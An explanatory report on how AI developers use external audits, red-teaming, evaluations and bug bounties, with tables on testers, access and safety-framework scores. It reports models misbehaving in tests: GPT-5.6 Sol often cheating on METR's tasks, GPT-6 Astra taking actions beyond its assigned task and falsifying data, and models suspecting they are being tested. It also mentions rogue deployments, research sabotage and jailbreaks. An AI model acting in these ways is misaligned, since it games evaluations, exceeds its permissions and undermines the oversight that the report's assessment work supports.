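# Which AI developers and deployers use external safety audits and red-teaming

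## What external audits and red-teaming are, and how their use is measured

In external audits and red-teaming, people outside an AI company test its systems or check its safety practices. Both are forms of external assessment. Outsiders do some of these assessments by arrangement with the company, some at a government's initiative, and some without the company's help.

In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, early access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). METR set the model software tasks to try to estimate its time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, and the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those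 attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them. METR (2026) regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still judged, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the write-up. METR says it changed no conclusions for them, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential material.

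A developer, such as OpenAI, trains AI models or substantially modifies them. A deployer uses AI in its own work, as a hospital does when it summarises patient notes with another company's model. Many companies are both. Most thinking about AI audits concerns only developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors, covers only developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. It focuses on them because a safety fix in the underlying model carries over into every product built on it. It adds that an audit of a downstream company, such as the hospital, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

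### The forms of external assessment

People use "audit" and "red-teaming" loosely for several different services. A useful description of each service covers what the assessor receives, does with it, and produces.

In a third-party evaluation, such as METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol, the assessor gets access to a model, runs its own or agreed tests, and reports what the model can do or tends to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of tendencies in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, casts a model as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and watches whether it sabotages safety research. The institute also checks whether the model can tell the simulation from real use, since a model that can may behave well only during tests.

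Red-teaming starts from similar access, but the testers try to make the system fail, using the tricks a malicious user might try, and report the attacks that worked. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed search proves much less, because a more determined attacker might have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, the older practice of hiring people to break into a company's computer network. It is also not always clear how much of the testing outsiders did. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Under a heading for external evaluations, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material the model reads) that OpenAI ran "in collaboration with" the security firm Gray Swan.

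An assessor can also examine the company's own tests rather than the model itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, divides this work into re-running selected tests, checking whether the tests measure what they claim to, and checking the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The assessor works mostly from documents and then agrees or disagrees with the company. For example, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written with access to non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

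The same Frontier Model Forum report lists another purpose for outside help, which it calls supplementation. Outsiders fill gaps in the developer's expertise or staffing, for example when it lacks a biologist or needs more people during a busy month. This work is external but does little to check the developer, and a list of a company's outside partners doesn't show which kind of work each one did.

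An audit in the strict sense compares something with a stated standard and delivers a conclusion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against rules or guidelines fixed in advance. Companies also run internal audits with their own staff, but outsiders seldom see the results and tend not to trust them. An external audit can cover a whole organisation, and Brundage and colleagues think it should. An assessor might correctly find a company's flagship product well controlled, yet never learn of an internal model with wider permissions and weaker monitoring. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases like this, where a true finding leaves a false impression.

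In February and March 2026, METR carried out something close to an organisational audit of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, a better arrangement than the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol three months later. But they could redact their own information, and METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central. It also had no fixed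 standard to judge the companies against, so this was an audit only in a loose sense.

Certification ends in something closer to a pass-or-fail decision. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. In certain cases the assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. It reads the technical documentation, checks the risk management and may test the system to decide whether it meets the Act's requirements.

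A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw in a company's product. The company publishes the rules and rewards, and pays more for more serious flaws. It receives reports from outsiders over time instead of one report from a contractor. Bounties came from computer security, and AI companies long used them mainly for security holes, doing much less for researchers who found that a model behaved dangerously.

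### Commissioned, government and uninvited testing

An external assessment counts as commissioned if the assessor arranged it with the developer or deployer, whether or not money changes hands. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve are partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that METR could test without permission because anyone can download them. The partnerships count as commissioned even though METR accepts no payment for them, though the companies do supply free access and usage credits.

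Governments test models for their own purposes, with the developer's consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some tests can take place in classified settings. This access is deep by the standards of the field, but very little of what the tests find becomes public. A developer's participation also doesn't necessarily mean that it sought criticism.

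Some researchers test AI products without an invitation from the developer, using them as any customer would. For years, the terms of service stood in their way. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading generative AI developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The terms in effect prohibited safety research such as "jailbreaking", or coaxing a model past its restrictions, and researchers who tried it risked suspension or legal action. Security researchers who probe ordinary software have safe harbours, which are promises from companies not to punish work done in good faith. The Stanford researchers wanted the same for AI, as did more than 350 researchers and advocates who signed an open letter in March 2024.

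That review is dated, and its count of seven developers should not be taken to describe policies in late 2026. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbours, but narrower ones that would protect only assessors who followed established good practice, so that the protection did not become a general immunity. The visible growth has been among assessors whom companies invited. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and four of the largest developers had given METR access to internal models. Uninvited researchers can publish whatever they find, but they see only what customers see. METR saw much more but had to negotiate what it could publish.

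### AI Assurance Levels

The form of an assessment and who arranged it are not enough to determine how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, given the time and access available, so a company could in principle receive a damning verdict at the highest level.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What may still escape notice | Rough cost |
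|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a query interface, chain of thought, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, full safety documents, staff across several departments | Trouble in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
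| AAL-3, high | Several years | Model weights, training data, any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Tricks that no designer of the checks has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain. The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Audits up to AAL-2 can catch carelessness, and AAL-2 audits can also catch a company that presents only its best test results, but they all assume that the company is not actively lying. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. AAL-4 drops the rest, and is intended for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are complying with an AI safety agreement. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the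 time of writing.

They call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI", and most evaluations fall short of it. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. A few got access before launch, though rarely more than a few weeks before, and they worked largely through a query interface, with little view of the model's internals, its training data or the developer's own records. Evaluators' results applied to systems at one point in time, and companies went on changing those systems. Evaluators examined models much more than the organisations behind them, and they returned for later evaluations only if the developer wanted them to. At AAL-1 the auditor still trusts most of what the company states, and the authors concede that some professions would not call the result an audit. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that its models would commit sabotage,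 among the first work to reach even this level.

Several of the paper's authors work for assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them an interest in defining levels of assurance above current practice. Some of their account of current practice also rests on their own experience where they had no published source. But their judgement is easier to believe because it places the assessors' own work at the lowest level, AAL-1. METR's company-level exercise, which began a month after the paper appeared, went beyond AAL-1 in scope because it covered internal models and whole companies. It probably falls short of AAL-2, where auditors draw conclusions mainly from direct evidence that they gather over months, because METR's assessment window lasted four weeks and METR relied in part on what the companies told it.

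### How researchers measure uptake

Uptake is the share of organisations that commission external assessments, and how frequent and thorough those assessments are. No register records it, so researchers can count only public disclosures, whether voluntary or required, and these can overstate or understate uptake.

Measuring developers' use of outside testing usually starts with their system cards. These appear with major models and sometimes name the outside testers, but they don't have to follow a common format. Brundage and colleagues found reporting sparse and inconsistent, with methods often missing. They noted that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors, so a count of named assessors would give the company a zero. Names can also mislead because they don't show what kind of work the assessor did. For example, within a few months METR (2025) reported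 on both a pre-release test of an OpenAI model and a review of Anthropic's own risk report.

A model may have been tested externally even if its system card doesn't mention it. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations include some of advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. Unreleased models have no public cards, so a count based on system cards misses those tests. METR's pilot allowed participants to "exit silently", so if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, the public would have no way to know.

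The opposite mistake is to assume that a named evaluator tested a model in depth. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has headings for external testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, so a researcher counting headings would credit the model with three outside assessments. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what developers have disclosed about testing time; miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, while the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act suggests at least 20 business days for most serious risks. Apollo looked at the model, decided that proper experiments would take too long, and gave no formal assessment.

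Questionnaires sent to developers can collect information that model and system cards omit, and scorecards such as the AI Safety Index draw on them. The companies being assessed supply the answers, usually without supporting documents, and those with little to report have the least reason to reply. A missing answer may mean that nobody did any testing, or that a lawyer advised the company not to respond.

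Legal filings have the advantage that a false one can carry a penalty. However, they exist only where a law requires them, so they don't cover companies below its threshold, and they may not record whether an outsider took part. Under the EU's regime for high-risk systems, for example, every system needs a signed declaration of conformity, but a notified body, which is an outside assessor, examines only some of them. Counting declarations as external audits would therefore overstate the number of audits, because much of the total would be companies' assessments of their own systems.

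Deployers often have no model card or regulatory filing to examine, so their use of audits has to be measured through surveys of firms. Surveys can cover thousands of organisations that would otherwise go unobserved, but respondents may mean different things by "audit". A manager who ticks "yes, we audit our AI" may be thinking of an outside specialist, the firm's internal audit team, or a certificate from the software vendor. Unless the questionnaire separates these, the resulting percentage is at best an upper limit on external assessment. Firms that already have an AI policy are also probably more likely to respond.

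## What the leading developers commission

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the fullest comparison of how leading developers use outside testers. Twice a year the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They read system cards and other public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey with six questions about outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the Index began.

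The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and takes their statements as true. Its letter grades also reflect its own firm views. One of its 37 indicators, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The factual entries are therefore more useful here than the grades.

### Testing before release, to June 2026

The table covers one flagship model from each company. A "no-refusals" model runs without filters and has been prepared by its developer to answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers want it because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

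| Company and model | Outside testers named | Risk areas | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Hacking, misaligned behaviour | Pre-release versions, with full chain of thought for the misalignment tests | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also writes a summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Deception, biology, hacking, jailbreaks | No-refusals model, chain of thought on request, two to three weeks at most | OpenAI must approve anything about pre-release tests and has the final say over its system card |
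| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation | Safety filters off, two to three weeks at most | Google writes a summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Deception and loss of control, hacking, biology, harmful requests, jailbreaks | No-refusals model | Not stated; Meta summarised Apollo's findings |
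| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified in the system card | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; Z.ai told the survey that it commissioned no such testing | – | – | – |

The survey asked companies to choose from five levels of access, from the ordinary public interface to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI and Meta chose the middle level, the no-refusals model. Google DeepMind chose the level below, in which the company switches off its filters but the model may still refuse requests because of its training. No company reported letting outsiders retrain a model or inspect its weights. Anthropic did not answer this question or the ones about how long testers had and how many queries they could send.

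OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave its longest-serving tester more than two weeks of continuous access but no more than three. That is less than the 20 business days in the EU's code.

Anthropic's entry lists one tester, UK AISI, which did two different jobs. It had Opus 4.7 attack a simulated corporate network and put the model's progress at about five hours of human work, in an attack that would take a person more than ten. It also audited the model's behaviour for signs of misalignment, with and without the model's reasoning switched on. OpenAI spread similar work over more organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found no evidence that the version of GPT-5.5 it received carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models.

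Companies often change a model or its safeguards after outsiders have tested them. OpenAI said in the survey that it had shown UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its internal policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. This is unusually deep access, but Transformer, a news site about AI, reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. That is slightly unfair, since the red-teamers were outsiders too, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the result, and UK AISI, the assessor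 with the best claim to independence, could not confirm it.

The survey also asked whether each company had released the same version that went through its final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes afterwards and had not mentioned them in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The institute printed the same reply for OpenAI, including the reference to Gemini, which looks like a copying error, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown.

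Much of the information in Google DeepMind's row, including the names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, comes from its survey reply. The company's documents on Gemini, as the institute summarises them, refer only to "third-party evaluators". These evaluators' work included realistic hacking scenarios, radicalisation and harms to democracy, and whether a scheming model could sabotage AI research. Most of that detail comes from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google points readers to in the newer model's card.

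Meta named the most organisations, eight, but the work of four is hard to classify. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped with biosecurity, and Meta says this help ranged from threat modelling and experiment design to interpreting the results. Some of this is supplementation, which the Index doesn't separate from independent testing. Meta also didn't say whether its testers had financial or commercial ties to it. The institute had asked about such ties because it wanted to record all outside testing and judge the testers' independence separately.

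The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and co-funded a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories measured whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work in a biological-threat scenario. The control group had only the internet. The institute lists the trial under Google DeepMind, although it was a shared project that belonged to no single company.

The timing of outside testing also varies. OpenAI told the survey that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after it was in broad use inside the company, while Meta said its outside tests came before such use. The order matters because some of the risks that worry evaluators, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, could arise during internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use.

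The publication terms in the table are easiest to judge for OpenAI, which released excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Developers usually grant access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under OpenAI's terms, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is any work a tester produces with them. Testers need written approval to publish. Under some of the excerpts, these duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. Testers can publish freely about the released model if they test it separately, as can any other customer unless OpenAI suspends their account.

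The blank rows in the table rest on different evidence. Z.ai answered the survey question directly, but the form listed its older model, GLM-4.6, and the institute's table applies the answer to GLM-5. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published nothing on the subject and did not answer the survey, so we can say only that they have disclosed no outside testing.

xAI's row is probably out of date. The institute used the card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, while its own benchmark tables already covered Grok 4.3. The company's May 2026 agreement with CAISI came too late for that card, and it does not show that xAI has hired a private evaluator.

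### Newer models, to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since the institute stopped collecting evidence. The next table lists outside testers of those models, though each model may have had others.

| Model | Release | Outside testers include | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Autonomy and AI self-improvement |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks |
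| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | Ability to automate AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Out-of-scope actions, data falsification, prompt injection |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | UK AISI, Frontier Design, METR | Capabilities and alignment |

Anthropic's list has grown since Opus 4.7. Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the three outside bodies tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic itself is the source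 of the claim that Fable's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. Those safeguards matter because they are the only difference between Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic now also includes METR's work in its formal risk assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's guide to the system card, lists a METR report on the model's capabilities among the evaluations Anthropic carries out under its safety framework. In September, Anthropic had described METR's findings on the 5.1 models as consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. That is Anthropic's summary, and METR had publicly disagreed with the company over its February risk report.

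Both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also weakens outside tests, since evaluators have no obvious way to make a test look like real use to a model that already expects to be tested.

For GPT-6 Astra, the available results are mixed. UK AISI found that in a minority of cases the model took actions beyond its assigned task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Apollo Research found that the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, which judged that the outside testing added "texture rather than reassurance". Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised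 the card's alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

*Deployment safety*, OpenAI's public list of recent safety documents, had no separate card for GPT-6.2 Astra as of 24 November. OpenAI now covers some new models in short addenda to older cards, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. This makes it harder to tell which outside tests apply to which model, and a missing card does not show that nobody outside OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

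For the other seven companies, the June entries are the latest that allow a like-for-like comparison, but they do not cover models released since, such as Google's Gemini 4.

### Outside review of a company's own tests

The institute has a separate indicator for independent review of safety evaluations. To score well, a company must commission outside experts to check whether its own dangerous-capability tests were accurate, properly run and good enough, and whether it interpreted the results correctly. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

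This result looks damning partly because the institute searched only for reviews attached to each company's current flagship model. That excluded two reviews of this kind: METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and an outside review that OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

To test whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI retrained the model for those purposes itself, a process called adversarial fine-tuning. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its method instead. Over several weeks it gave them records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their recommendations. OpenAI says it changed the final process as a result. It published the suggestions it adopted and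 its reasons for rejecting the others.

The gpt-oss exercise fits the second half of the institute's definition fairly well, since the assessors judged the quality of the tests and pointed out gaps that bore on the decision. It fits the first half less well, because the assessors saw records that OpenAI had chosen to share, and OpenAI does not report that they confirmed the records were complete. The description of the review is also OpenAI's own, though OpenAI published the suggestions it rejected, so readers can see where the two sides disagreed.

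Meta may deserve some credit on this indicator too. It said in the survey that its biosecurity partners' work included the "validation of evaluation results", which sounds close to what the institute was looking for. The institute classified this as pre-release testing and marked Meta "Not Mentioned" for independent review. Meta's description is too brief to show which category is right.

The nine blank entries are better read as meaning that no company had made outside review a documented part of releasing its flagship model by June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had outside reviews on particular questions. The gap matters because a review covers things that an outside test of the model misses. UK AISI can find that a model is good at hacking without learning whether the developer's own hacking tests were any good, and the developer relies heavily on its own tests when it decides to release.

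### Promises in safety frameworks

The Index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, which also develop AI models. All three published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores their frameworks and those of nine other companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

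One criterion is external audit. Scores run from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the idea, and 50% means it addresses the idea with important gaps. The researchers gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may". They read only the frameworks and took them at face value, so a score reflects what a company has written, which may promise more or less than the company does in practice.

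| Company | Score on external audit | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside advice on capability and safeguard assessments |
| Anthropic | 75% | Third-party compliance reviews about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress-testing of safeguards |
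| Cohere | 25% | Independent penetration testing and red-teaming with external parties |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with no commitment to an audit |
| Microsoft | 10% | Remarks on the value of external review, with no concrete commitment |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, ranks first. SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42's promise of yearly audits is explicit enough to justify a high score, but the ranking warrants a little caution because the scorers' own client or partner leads it. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, scored lowest of the twelve overall, at 8%, but did better on this criterion than Google DeepMind or Meta.

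Anthropic's 75% also needs context because its framework described checks of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor under that framework could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report when it had promised one, but would not assess whether the report's conclusion was right. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do examine the conclusions, although the framework did not require those reviews.

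The paper describes no commitment to external audit by Amazon or Nvidia, and both also scored 0% on internal audit. Amazon did have the most detailed security measures of any company, at 74%, and Nvidia scored highest for risk culture because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers. Microsoft led on internal audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit procedures. Microsoft's clearest public commitment to outside testing of its models is its May 2026 agreement with CAISI.

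Companies were also scored on whether outsiders could check particular parts of their safety work, and these scores were lower still. OpenAI scored 50% on whether third parties would vet how it monitors its safeguards, Anthropic and G42 scored 25% each, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The other eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, scored zero. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet its tests of dangerous capabilities, and all twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

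These promises don't closely match the record of testing. Meta scored 10% and named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark, while Anthropic scored 75% and named one for Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind, which also scored 10%, gave three testers a version of Gemini with its filters off. xAI promised little, and its entry is empty. Part of the mismatch arises because the audit criterion mostly concerns whether a company follows its own rules, whereas the Index mostly records tests of models. But it does suggest that a company's framework is a poor guide to which outsiders it invites in. A framework can also understate what a company does. Four companies let METR publish its early 2026 report on their internal models without requiring their approval, which none of them had promised in their frameworks.

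Stelling and colleagues note that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. The Index covers neither G42 nor Cohere, so it can't be used to check whether their promised audits and tests took place.

The frameworks have also changed since the scoring, or during it:

- Anthropic replaced the version that the researchers scored, from May 2025, with version 3 in February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. In July the Future of Life Institute still credited its framework with commitments to third-party audits, so that part seems to have survived in some form.
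- xAI loosened its wording between February and August 2025. The earlier draft committed the company to external red-teaming of its safeguards. The later one says only that xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores fell accordingly.
- Google DeepMind has moved to version 3.1, and the institute recommends that it establish an independent audit.
- Meta now refers to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2. The institute recommends that it set up a way of auditing it.

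The institute includes OpenAI among the companies that updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It judges that some of the new versions still lack "genuinely independent audits". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai have published no framework at all, although Mistral and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul pledge to write one.

### Bug bounties

Five of the nine companies in the Index pay outsiders who report flaws, but only some pay for reports of dangerous model behaviour. Anthropic runs a private programme through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, here those that block harmful questions about biology. The programme also accepts reports of ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, which ran from 23 April to 22 June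 2026, covered only biological risks and offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five of its test questions. OpenAI called the programme public, though people had to apply or be invited.

Google's programme is open to almost anyone and covers security and abuse problems in its AI products. It pays up to $20,000 before an adjustment for the quality of the report. The highest rewards are for "rogue actions", where an attacker gets a flagship product to do something it should not. The programme partly covers how the model behaves, but it focuses more on attacks on products and their users than on what the model might teach someone about weapons.

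The bounty programmes at Meta and xAI are closer to traditional security. Meta pays between $500 and $30,000 for privacy or security problems in its AI, such as a technique for extracting training data. The Future of Life Institute's summary praises Meta because Meta's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its detailed entry says the programme is restricted to privacy and security. The detailed entry is probably correct, because it cites Meta's own rules. xAI pays up to $20,000 for conventional flaws such as broken login checks, and explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. The institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral.

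The two programmes that reward the most dangerous discoveries also have the strictest confidentiality rules. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model answers and findings. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, provided they give notice, but may withhold the reward if publication puts users in immediate danger.

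## What a developer needs in-house before outsiders can test its models

When a developer commissions an outside test, its own staff must still choose the question, prepare a version of the model, protect it while outside testers use it, and decide what to do about the results. The table follows a pre-release test from start to finish, drawing on industry guidance and on tests whose arrangements are public.

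| Step | What the developer needs | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Staff who can turn a worry into a claim that a test could support or undermine | A test that answers the wrong question |
| Choosing an evaluator | Staff who can judge a tester's skill, independence and security | A choice made on reputation, or too late to get anyone |
| Contract and confidentiality | Lawyers who can protect secrets without silencing the tester | Delay, refusal or a blanket gag |
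| Access | Systems that can serve an unreleased model safely, with and without its safeguards | Testers see only what customers see |
| Computing and support | Spare computing capacity and engineers to answer questions | A low score that reflects a poor set-up |
| Results | Staff who can read test records and spot a misleading score | False comfort or false alarm |
| Fixes | Time before release, and someone with the authority to delay it | Findings that change nothing |
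| Publication | Reviewers who can remove secrets quickly and leave conclusions alone | Silence, or only the company's summary |

### Deciding what to test

A worry such as "the model might help hackers" can't be tested until someone turns it into a narrower claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts such claims into three kinds. Some concern what a model can do at its best, so testers should give it the tools and budget that a skilled user would have. Others compare models, so testers should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. The rest concern safeguards, so testers should try the strongest attack that the expected adversary could mount. A test built for comparison can badly understate what a model can do, so a developer whose staff don't know the difference may order the wrong test and be falsely reassured by the result.

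The staff also need to have documented their tests and content policy. An assessor who re-runs a developer's test needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. A company that has never tested its own models has nothing for an outsider to re-run. Red-teamers work better with a list of known weaknesses, so they don't spend time rediscovering them, and a clear policy on unacceptable content, so they know what counts as a successful attack.

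A key question in METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was how the model compared with the "Critical" level, which OpenAI's safety framework already defined. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had used in its review of four companies earlier in the year, so somebody at OpenAI had to know which answers were out of date.

### Choosing an evaluator and agreeing terms

Few outside organisations can test a developer's models, but the developer still has to judge whether a candidate knows the subject, uses sound methods and can protect confidential material. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it checks each outside tester's independence, including its governance and commercial ties. A start-up with no one to run such checks would have to rely on the tester's reputation.

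Even a well-prepared developer may not find an outside tester. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working on a longer project with OpenAI. If this can happen to OpenAI, a less prominent company that starts looking a month before launch may well find nobody.

A developer also needs a contract with the evaluator. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check the text for secrets and leave the conclusions alone, but OpenAI's legal rights were broader. Lawyers could fix this with a clause that lets the company remove confidential details but not block findings. Drafting that clause takes more care than reusing a blanket agreement, and in-house lawyers have little reason to do it unless someone senior asks. Smaller developers can start from the contract excerpts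 that OpenAI has published, although OpenAI wrote those to protect itself.

### Access to the model

METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let it send requests while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI therefore had to run two versions of the unreleased model for outsiders, one of them without guardrails.

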